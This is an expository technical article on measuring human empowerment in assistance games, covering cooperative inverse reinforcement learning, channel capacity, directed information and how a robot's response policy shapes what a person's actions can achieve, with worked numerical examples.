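# Human empowerment in assistance games: how a robot's responses change what a person's actions can bring about

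## Assistance games and the measurement of information

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot works for a person whose goal only the person knows. Researchers use it to study how a machine should behave when nobody has fully specified its objective. "Robot" here means any artificial agent, with or without a body. Human empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence what happens later. A robot that reacts to a person changes what that person's actions can bring about, so its responses can change the person's empowerment.

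When heavy objects block a person's way down a corridor, a robot could move the objects aside so the person can walk to the far end, or it could carry the person there. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to argue that the boundary between assisting people and solving their tasks for them has no clear definition, and adds that either kind of help may be appropriate, depending on the context.

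Both robots succeed if we judge them only by where the person ends up. They differ in what would have happened if the person had acted otherwise. When the robot clears the floor, the person can stop halfway or turn back and so end up somewhere else. When the robot carries the person, they arrive at the far end however they move their legs. To state this difference exactly, we need a model of the situation that the person and the robot share, and a way to measure how strongly one thing depends on another.

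### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model now more commonly called an "assistance game". Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's reward function from their behavior. The paper identifies two problems with building a helpful robot this way. First, a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that they want coffee should not come to want coffee itself. Second, the method treats the robot as a passive observer of someone who acts as if alone, which leaves no room for explaining, asking or showing. The paper instead models the person and the robot as players in a cooperative game with a shared reward.

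A cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the parts of the definition. A human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes) and cannot tell the robot which. At each step, each adds one unit of an ingredient or nothing.

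| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of world states s, which both players can see | the amount of each ingredient prepared so far |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing |
| T | the transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions | the chosen units join the meal |
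| Θ | the set of possible goal parameters θ, of which only the human sees the true one | sandwich or soup |
| R | the reward, which both players share and which depends on θ | 1 for the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the probabilities of the starting state and of θ | an empty counter, and the odds of each recipe |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count | how much a delayed meal loses in value |

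The game begins with a random draw from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At each time step t, both players see the state s and choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ. They then both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) and see each other's actions, and the state changes to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The human's policy πᴴ can depend on θ, and the robot's policy πᴿ cannot. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total of discounted reward:

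J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The robot, then, has a fixed objective, which is to maximize the human's reward, and what it lacks is knowledge of what that reward is. It represents its uncertainty as a belief b, a probability for each possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief (together with θ, in the human's case), so the robot need not keep the full history of play. After a human action, Bayes' rule revises the belief:

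b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b; θ)

The last factor is the probability that a human with goal θ would have acted this way. The robot can therefore draw different conclusions about θ from the same action, depending on the policy it attributes to the human.

In one robot plan that Malik and colleagues describe, the robot first adds meat, which both recipes need. If the human meanwhile adds bread or tomatoes, the robot then adds another unit of the same ingredient; if the human adds meat, the robot does nothing. A human who wants soup and knows this plan has good reason to start with tomatoes. Soup needs bread too, but starting with bread would lead the robot to add a second unit and ruin the soup. Adding bread works as a request for a sandwich only because of the robot's response policy, which is the robot's policy seen as a rule for reacting to what the human does.

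### Why the human has a reason to teach

The human may even accept a small loss to be understood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an office-supplies game in which the human acts once and then the robot does. The human can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

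A human who considered only their own output would make two staples whenever θ was below one half. If the human makes two staples, a robot that expects such behavior infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the human values both equally and makes 50 of each.

Now suppose that θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9. One of each is worth only 1.00, but the robot's response is worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on their own turn, the human gains 4.1 on the robot's. The two options are worth the same when 92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 (about 0.45). In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the human makes one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, whereas a human who ignored the robot's response would do so only at θ = 1/2. The shared reward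 gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate reward for either.

In an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the robot also helps a person with a hidden goal, but the person is part of the robot's environment. In an assistance game, the person is a player and can adapt to the robot. How much this adaptation helps depends on how the robot responds.

The standard solution method requires a search that grows quickly with the number of possible goals, because it treats each joint move as a robot action combined with a rule that assigns a human action to every goal. If the human and the robot have four actions each, two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 combinations, and ten recipes give more than four million. Malik and colleagues shrink the search by first fixing how the robot will respond later. The planner can then calculate the human's best action for each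 goal directly, so it only has to search over the robot's four actions.

An optimal pair of policies is also an idealization, since it is the best that the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players in this way is infeasible. Malik and colleagues relax part of the idealization by allowing the human to make mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on its value to the human, including the value of the robot's later responses. The robot still needs a correct model of how people choose, and may infer the wrong goal without one.

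### Simultaneous moves and human-first moves

Papers on assistance games differ in their order of play. In the 2016 definition, the human and the robot choose their actions at the same time, so the robot can react to a human action only at the next step. The cooking plan above has this form, so the robot starts with an ingredient that suits either meal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead have the human act first at each step. The robot sees this action before choosing its own, and the two actions together produce the next state. The robot's belief therefore needs two symbols, b at the start of the step and b⁺ after the robot sees the human's action. The robot's policy becomes πᴿ(aᴿ | s, b⁺, aᴴ), whereas under simultaneous moves it can be at most πᴿ(aᴿ | s, b), because the robot has not seen the current human action.

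Over a long game, the choice between simultaneous and human-first moves may amount to a delay of one step. In the kitchen it causes no delay, since the pair can finish either meal in two steps under both orders. The difference is larger over a single step. When both move simultaneously, the human's action affects the next state only directly, through T, because the robot cannot yet react. If the human moves first, the action also affects the next state through the robot's response. A measurement of the human's one-step influence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the order of play.

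The 2016 definition covers games in which the players take turns. In the office-supplies game, the state includes a round counter, and the robot's action has no effect in the first round, nor does the human's in the second.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The tools for measuring dependence come from the study of telephone and radio links. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) extended work by Nyquist and Hartley to include noise, or random disturbance between what a sender puts in and what a receiver gets out. In this theory, a channel is a table that gives the probability of each output for each possible input. The input and output can be in the same place. MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the example of a disk drive, where someone writes a digit and later reads it from the same spot.

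Entropy measures uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of entropy is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. If one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Likewise, a robot in the kitchen that considers the two recipes equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty, and one that is 90 percent sure of the sandwich has about 0.47 bits.

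Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much, on average, as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

MacKay's example disk drive stores zeros and ones, and each digit has a 10 percent chance of flipping before anyone reads it. If a user writes zeros and ones equally often, the digits that come out are also half zeros and half ones, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who knows what the user wrote is still unsure whether the digit flipped, and that uncertainty is the 0.47 bits calculated above. The mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

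Errors in a tenth of the digits destroy almost half of the information because the reader does not know which digits are wrong, and so has to doubt all of them a little. If the drive flipped half of its digits at random, the output would carry no information. If it flipped every digit, the output would carry the full bit again, because the reader could reverse it. Mutual information measures how reliably the output depends on the input, regardless of whether the output is the one the sender wanted.

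The result also depends on how the user behaves. A user who writes zeros 90 percent of the time gets only about 0.21 bits through the same drive, and one who always writes zero gets none. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

For this drive, the maximum occurs when zeros and ones are equally frequent, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits per digit. Capacity is the most information a sender could get through the channel. It depends on the channel, not on what any actual sender does.

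For engineers, the capacity of 0.53 bits per digit limits how much the drive can store reliably. Writing every digit three times and taking a majority vote lowers the error rate from 10 percent to about 3 percent, but it triples the space needed. MacKay calculates that reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ this way would take about 60 copies of each digit. Shannon proved that much better codes exist. At any rate below capacity, long enough blocks can make the error rate as small as desired, so 10,000 digits on this drive could hold nearly 5,300 bits with almost no errors. This guarantee requires many uses of the channel. For a single digit, 0.53 bits is only an average reduction in uncertainty, and a person who makes one decision in front of a robot is closer to this case.

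Suppose the two recipes in the kitchen are equally likely, and the human starts with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup but mixes the two up 10 percent of the time. After seeing the first ingredient, the robot is 90 percent sure of the recipe and has gained the same 0.53 bits. If the human always started with meat, the robot would learn nothing about the recipe, although the meal would be just as far along.

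These bits measure what the robot learns, because the channel's input is the person's goal and its output is the person's action. In the corridor, empowerment is the capacity of a different channel, whose input is the person's action and whose output is the person's later position.

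## Empowerment as the capacity of the channel from actions to future states

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 in two papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*. They wanted a utility function that any animal or robot could follow, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every task. They observed that sugar helps a bacterium, rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person in the same way, by giving each more options. Counting the available actions does not measure these options. An agent with a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result has no control, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results has two options.

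They therefore measured the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it later perceives. The agent starts in state s and performs n actions, and the output is the state n steps later:

Empₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The channel's input is a whole sequence of actions, which the formula treats as a single symbol. In the original papers, the output is the agent's sensor reading. In an assistance game the human sees the full state, so the state can replace the sensor reading.

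Empowerment measures what the agent could influence, because it is a maximum over distributions of actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, stress that even an agent that seeks high empowerment uses the maximizing distribution only to score the states it might move to, and does not follow it when acting.

When a robot is present, the human's channel is the probability of each later state given each human action, with the robot's response policy held fixed. The examples below mostly leave out the robot to show how the measure works on its own.

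### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state. Knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Sₙ). The entropy of a quantity with N possible values is at most log₂ N, and it reaches that value when all N are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing evenly among those sequences. So in a deterministic world:

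Empₙ(s) = log₂ (number of states reachable from s in n steps)

For example, a person in a room of 5 × 5 cells can move north, south, east or west or stay put at each step. A move into a wall has no effect. The state is the person's position.

| Steps | From the center | From a corner | Locked in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |
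| 4 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |

Each additional bit of empowerment means twice as many reachable states. The locked-in person can attempt the same 25 two-step sequences as anyone else, but all of them end in the same place, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Maximizing over ways of choosing actions matters even in this simple room. From the center, the 25 two-step sequences end in 13 cells. Five lead back to the center, and only one leads to the cell two steps north. A person who picked among the 25 sequences uniformly at random would achieve 3.54 bits of mutual information. To reach the maximum of 3.70 bits, they would have to favor the sequences with rarer endings.

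Klyubin and colleagues did the same calculation on an endless grid, where n steps reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Five steps reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, wherever the agent starts. They then placed a box on the grid. A box that the agent cannot move blocks some paths, so empowerment near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment near it to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places.

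### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Noise lowers empowerment because an action no longer determines which state follows. If a person can step left or right but goes the wrong way 10 percent of the time, their empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1, the same as the capacity of MacKay's disk drive.

In that example, choosing left and right equally often is best because the noise affects both actions alike. Choosing actions equally often is not always best. Suppose a door between two rooms sticks half the time, and a person can either wait or try the door. Waiting always leaves them where they are, while trying moves them to the other room half the time. If they end up in the other room, they must have tried the door, but if they are still in the first room, they may have done either.

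The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972, finds the capacity of such a channel by repeated improvement. It starts with any distribution p(a) that gives every action some probability. It then calculates, for each action,

d(a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ]

where p(s′) is the probability of each outcome averaged over all the actions. The number d(a) measures, in bits, how much the outcomes of action a stand out from the average. The algorithm multiplies each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and begins again. At every round, the average of d(a) under p(a) is the current estimate of the capacity.

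In the door example, a person who is equally likely to wait or try the door ends up in the other room a quarter of the time. Waiting then has a d of 0.415 and trying has a d of 0.208, so the first estimate of the capacity is their average, 0.311 bits. Because waiting has the larger d, its share rises from 50 to about 54 percent, and the estimate rises to 0.317 bits. The shares settle at 60 percent for waiting and 40 percent for trying. Both actions then have a d of 0.322, so the capacity is 0.322 bits. A door that always opened would give 1 bit, so a door that sticks half of the time removes about two thirds of the person's influence.

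The starting distribution must give every action a nonzero probability, because each update multiplies the probabilities and a zero would stay zero. According to *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019), the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N over N rounds. The number of action sequences is a bigger problem. With five actions, ten steps allow almost 9.8 million sequences, each with its own row of outcome probabilities, so researchers who train robots to empower people estimate empowerment by sampling or with learned models.

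Other agents can also be a source of noise. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) obtain the human's channel by averaging over the actions the robot might take. If the robot acts at random, this averaging makes the outcomes of the human's different actions harder to tell apart. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use the same effect to motivate artificial agents to avoid unpredictable neighbors.

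### Why a correlation does not count

Mutual information is symmetric, so we cannot tell from a high value whether the actions affect the states or the states affect the actions. To avoid this problem when defining empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" whose action sequence does not depend on the state of the world. Salge and colleagues adopt Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which calls setting a variable from outside an intervention. The channel has to contain the probability of each outcome when someone sets the action, which can differ from how often the action and outcome occur together.

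The difference can be large, as in the cooking task. Suppose the human has already told the robot the recipe, and the two now move simultaneously. Both add tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich. Over many meals, with both recipes equally common, the human's ingredient predicts the robot's perfectly, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But if the human had reached for something else at this step, the robot would still have added the same ingredient. The human's current action has no influence on the robot's, because both actions follow from the recipe.

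Ay and Polani (2006) analyze this structure in general form in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. In their example, a node W takes the value 0 or 1 at random, and nodes X and Y each copy it, so X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information. They define the information flow from X to Y as the mutual information that remains when someone sets X from outside. In this example, the flow is zero. Their measure uses a given distribution over the settings of X, whereas empowerment uses the distribution that produces the largest flow.

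Records of past behavior may not be enough to calculate the flow. In another example from Ay and Polani, a fourth node Z copies X in one version of the system. In a second version, Z copies X only if X and Y agree, and otherwise takes a random value. X and Y always agree when nobody interferes, so the two versions produce identical data. But if someone holds Y fixed and varies X, 1 bit flows from X to Z in the first version and only about 0.31 bits in the second. So to measure a person's influence, we need either a correct model of how the world responds or a chance to see the person do something unusual.

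Observation is sufficient under some conditions. Salge and colleagues require that the action and the outcome have no common cause and that the outcome does not affect the action. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) shows that observing and intervening give the same probabilities when the variables in question include all the direct causes of the outcome. In the kitchen, an observer who also accounted for what the robot already believed would find no remaining dependence between the two ingredients.

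### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

The definition so far is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to all n actions in advance. People usually adjust to what happens as they act. If later actions can depend on earlier states, the measure is closed-loop.

The person at the sticking door now has two steps, and only the room they end up in counts. If they choose both actions in advance, their best chance of ending in the other room is one half. Trying twice does not improve it, because the second attempt may take them back. A person who sees the result of the first attempt can wait if they got through and try again if they did not. This succeeds three times out of four, which raises the capacity from 0.32 bits to about 0.56.

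In a deterministic world, nothing unexpected happens, so a person who knows the world gains nothing by watching. Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop calculations to make little difference in most settings and to require much more computation. They also report an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback does increase empowerment.

Once actions respond to states, ordinary mutual information is no longer a safe measure. Imagine a lamp that turns on or off at random every minute, and a person who writes down, one minute later, what the lamp did. After ten minutes, the notes and the lamp share 9 bits of mutual information, although the person has never touched the lamp. Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990 on the basis of Hans Marko's earlier work on two-way communication, separates the two directions:

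I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much information the actions up to time t provide about the state at time t, beyond what the earlier states provide. The term excludes later actions, so a note about the lamp cannot count as influence over it. The directed information from the notes to the lamp is zero, and all 9 bits run from the lamp to the notes. The lamp is a version of an example in *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026), which also states Massey's conservation law. Under this law, the directed information from actions to states plus the directed information from earlier states to actions equals the ordinary mutual information.

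Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information from the human's actions to the whole sequence of states. The maximum is taken over all rules for choosing each action based on earlier states and actions. Closed-loop empowerment is at least as large as the open-loop value, because a fixed plan is one such rule and the final state is part of the sequence. If the set of actions Aᴴ is finite, closed-loop empowerment over T steps is at most T log₂ |Aᴴ|.

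This form also counts influence over the route. At the sticking door, each of the two steps adds 0.32 bits, for a total of 0.64. In the 5 × 5 room, a person at the center can reach 13 cells in two steps by 25 different paths, so counting paths raises their score from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. From a corner, 11 paths lead to 6 cells, and the score rises from 2.58 to 3.46 bits. Anyone comparing empowerment values from different papers needs to check whether each value counts destinations or paths.

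Directed information alone does not test for causation, because, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes, its definition involves no intervention. If we calculated it from records of the kitchen, we would still get 1 bit for the matching ingredients, because they appear at the same time step and the formula counts dependence within a step. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this by specifying the human's channel separately from the rule for choosing actions, and by letting that rule depend only on the past.

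### The horizon and the definition of a state

The number of steps n is a free choice, and it can change which situations look best. With one step, only the walls right next to the agent matter, so a person in the middle of a 3 × 3 cell would have the same 2.32 bits as a person in an open field. With too many steps, the differences also disappear. In the 5 × 5 room, the corner is as good as the center after eight steps, because a person can reach every position in the room from either one.

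Intermediate horizons are more informative. In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that an agent can reach as few as 11 cells in five steps from some positions and as many as 46 from others. This five-step calculation omits anything six or more steps away. With ten steps, the cells with the highest empowerment tended to be those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation included only nearby cells. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how generally this relationship holds.

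Empowerment depends just as much on how the state is defined. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand leads to a different state than turning it with the right only if the state includes the hands as well as the visible page. On their endless grid, the pushable box raises empowerment only if the agent's sensors register where the box is. Without such a sensor, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent still moves the box as before.

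The choice of what to include in the state also affects the empowerment of a person whom a robot carries down a corridor. If the state is only the person's place in the corridor, they have no influence over it. If it also includes the position of their legs, they can kick, and every distinguishable kick adds to their empowerment. In the formula, one bit of influence over leg positions counts as much as one bit of influence over the destination.

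Resolution has a similar effect. Suppose a person can stop at any point along a corridor ten meters long. Their empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if we divide the corridor into meters, and almost 10 bits if we divide it into centimeters. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats empowerment as a property of an agent and its environment only once the horizon and resolution are fixed. Empowerment values are comparable only if they use the same horizon and resolution.

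Empowerment also depends on what the agent is assumed to know when it acts. Suppose that pushing a switch up turns a lamp on and pushing it down turns it off, but that the wiring is reversed in half of all houses. A person who knows the wiring has full control over the lamp, or 1 bit of empowerment. If they don't know it, the lamp comes on half of the time whatever they do, and their empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues state the general rule, proved by Capdepuy, that average empowerment is at least as high with full knowledge of the state as with partial knowledge, and at least as high with partial knowledge as with none. A robot's response policy can resemble the wiring. If a person does not know how the robot will react, a calculation that assumes they do overstates what they can bring about on purpose.

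### Effective empowerment and its entropy limit

Calculating a maximum over all possible behavior requires knowledge of what would happen if the person did things they never do. A robot that learns from watching a person does not have such data. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore replaces the maximum with effective empowerment, the mutual information between the human's actions and later states under the policies that the human and the robot actually follow. In a given state sₜ, it is

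I(Aᴴₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

where S⁺ is a state some random number of steps into the future. The chance of looking one step further ahead falls by the discount factor γ each time, so nearby states count most. The full objective adds up these values over time, again with discounting:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(Aᴴₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ) ]

The paper gives two reasons for the change. The practical reason is that the only data available come from current behavior. The reason of principle is that ordinary empowerment gives a robot credit for opening up options the person will never use, while effective empowerment concentrates on the range of things the person does.

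It also has an odd consequence. Since mutual information is symmetric, we can write it in terms of the uncertainty about the action:

I(Aᴴₜ; S⁺ | sₜ) = H(Aᴴₜ | sₜ) − H(Aᴴₜ | S⁺, sₜ) ≤ H(Aᴴₜ | sₜ)

The inequality holds because the entropy of a choice among a finite set of actions cannot be negative. Effective empowerment in a state is therefore at most the entropy of the person's action in that state. If the state fully determines the action, both are zero.

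Effective empowerment is lowest when a person knows exactly what to do and highest when they do not care which action they take. A person at the center of the 5 × 5 room has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, because they could go to any of five cells. If they always step east, their effective empowerment is zero, whichever future state we look at. If they step east 90 percent of the time and otherwise stay put, it is at most 0.47 bits. If they choose among the five actions at random, it can reach the full 2.32 bits.

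A robot that learns from this score has difficulty with a decisive person. As long as the person keeps stepping east, the score in that state stays at zero whether the robot clears the other cells or blocks them. The score can rise only if the person becomes less predictable, or if the robot brings them into states where they are already less predictable.

The limit is less severe when the calculation combines several goals. Suppose a person at the center of the room goes east when they want coffee and west when they want tea, and wants each half of the time. Their action is certain given the goal, but an observer who sees only the room has 1 bit of uncertainty about the action, so effective empowerment can be as high as 1 bit. Its value then depends on how varied the person's goals are, and a person with one settled goal still has zero effective empowerment.

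*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes in its theoretical analysis that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. Such a person always acts with some randomness, so their score need not be zero. But the more reliably they pick a single best action for a given goal, the closer the limit for that goal comes to zero. Ordinary empowerment does not have this problem because its maximum does not depend on how the person behaves.

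### Whether people seek empowerment

Salge and colleagues suggest that people value being prepared, and that empowerment might measure preparedness. Their example is that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Their broader hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that behave, when they have no specific goal, as if they were maximizing empowerment. They do not claim that organisms calculate it, and they say that the work up to 2013 does not settle the question.

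*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. This fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. People with a task to complete will dislike losing control because it makes them fail, even if they do not value having options. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give people no task, or offer them extra options that do not help with their task.

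## How a robot's response policy changes what a human's action does

When a robot is present, the human's channel has to include the robot's reactions as well as the direct effects of the human's actions. We can derive this channel from the parts of the assistance game.

Suppose the human moves first. After the robot has seen action aᴴ and updated its belief from b to b⁺, it takes action aᴿ with probability πᴿ(aᴿ | s, b⁺, aᴴ), and the two actions lead to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance of that robot action followed by that state. Adding up the products for all the robot's actions gives the human's channel:

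p(s′ | s, b, aᴴ) = Σ over aᴿ of πᴿ(aᴿ | s, b⁺, aᴴ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

The updated belief b⁺ does not appear on the left because b, s and aᴴ determine it. The human's one-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel.

The human's action appears twice on the right. It affects the world directly through T and indirectly through πᴿ, which determines the robot's response. Designers mostly have to accept T, which describes the world, but they choose πᴿ. The same person in the same room can therefore have different amounts of empowerment depending on the robot's policy.

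### The trolley

A person has two buttons, marked left and right, and a robot drives a trolley to the left or right end of a track. The buttons aren't wired to anything. The robot sees which one the person presses and then drives the trolley, so T depends only on the robot's action.

| Robot's response policy | Trolley goes left after "left" | Trolley goes left after "right" | Person's empowerment |
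|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive left | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Pick an end at random | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Follow "left" always, "right" half of the time | 100% | 50% | 0.32 bits |
| Follow the press with 10 percent error | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Follow the press exactly | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Do the opposite of the press | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

The person has no influence over the trolley with either of the first two robots, although the first is perfectly predictable and the second is not. The robot that refuses half the requests to go right produces the same channel as the sticking door, and the one with a 10 percent error rate produces the same channel as MacKay's disk drive.

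The contrary robot gives the person a full bit of empowerment because someone who wants the trolley on the left can press "right". They have to know the robot's rule, as with the lamp whose wiring may be reversed, but here they can learn it from one press.

Now suppose there are no buttons, and the person pushes the trolley by hand, one meter to the left or right. The robot sees the push and can either add a one-meter push or stand still. If it stands still, the trolley ends up in one of two places, so the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If it always pushes the same way as the person, the trolley moves two meters, but the person still has 1 bit because there are only two outcomes.

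If the robot always pushes the opposite way, the trolley never moves, and the person's empowerment is zero. This robot reacts to the person as reliably as the helpful one does, but its reaction cancels the effect of the person's push. If it cancels the push 90 percent of the time and otherwise stands still, the person's push decides the outcome in one case out of ten, and their empowerment is 0.1 bits. A robot that ignores the person and pushes in a random direction leaves them with more empowerment, 0.5 bits, because the two pushes cancel half of the time and the trolley moves two meters in the person's direction the other half.

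### Reacting at once, reacting later and changing the environment

All the robots in the table except the first two react to the button press within the same step, which is possible only if the human moves first. If the human and robot move simultaneously, the person with the buttons has no one-step influence over the trolley, whichever robot they have. Both Ruiz-Serra et al. and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* use a robot policy that depends only on the current state, so their robots cannot react to the human's action within the same step.

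A robot can also react later, because the human's action has changed the state or the robot's belief. If we count the belief as part of the state, the channel over two steps is

p(s₂ | s₀, a₁, a₂) = Σ over s₁ of p(s₁ | s₀, a₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the human's two actions. Each factor already has the robot's action summed out. The second factor includes the robot's response to s₁, which depends partly on what the human did first. If the robot drives the trolley according to the previous press, the person has no influence over the trolley's position after one step and 1 bit after two.

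A robot's later reactions can also reduce a person's influence. Suppose the person pushes the trolley by hand, and at each step the robot pushes it back by its distance from the starting point at the beginning of that step. After one step the person has 1 bit, the same as without the robot, because there was nothing yet to correct. After ten steps without a robot, the trolley could be in any of 11 places, which gives the person 3.46 bits. With the robot, only the last push affects where the trolley ends up, so the person still has 1 bit. A one-step measurement gives the same result for this robot as for one that leaves the trolley alone.

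The remaining way for a robot to change a person's empowerment is to alter the environment before they act. Suppose closed gates on both sides of the trolley prevent either push from moving it. If the robot opens one gate, the person's empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit, even if the robot then ignores everything they do. T and the response policy are unchanged, but the person is now in a different state s, where the two pushes have different outcomes. Opening the second gate would not increase empowerment further, because a person who must push one way or the other would still have only two possible outcomes.

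Du and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot that operates four doors. Opening doors B and C increases the person's empowerment. Also opening A and D does not increase it further, because A is too small for the person to fit through and D leads to the same place as C.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a case in which the robot's body changes the environment. A laser blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and shields the gap. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in their way. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. Blocking the beam increases the person's empowerment only when they are close enough to walk through the gap within the time horizon.

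Comparing response policies in a single state shows how a robot's reactions affect the person, but not how the robot's earlier actions affected them by bringing that state about. To include those earlier effects, we have to compare the person's empowerment across states. Many real cases involve both kinds of effect. For example, a robot that opens a door when it sees someone walking toward it reacts to the person and also changes where their next steps can lead.

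### A limit on influence through the robot

The person with the buttons can affect the trolley only through the robot. In any such arrangement, the person's influence on the outcome cannot exceed their influence on the robot:

I(Aᴴ; S′ | s) ≤ I(Aᴴ; Aᴿ | s)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. To prove it, consider how much the human's action tells us about the robot's action and the outcome together. We can count this information in two orders. Leaving out the fixed state s to keep the formulas short:

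I(Aᴴ; Aᴿ, S′) = I(Aᴴ; Aᴿ) + I(Aᴴ; S′ | Aᴿ)

I(Aᴴ; Aᴿ, S′) = I(Aᴴ; S′) + I(Aᴴ; Aᴿ | S′)

The last term of the first line is zero because the press affects the trolley only through the robot's action. Once we know that action, also knowing the press doesn't help us predict where the trolley went. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. So I(Aᴴ; S′) is at most I(Aᴴ; Aᴿ).

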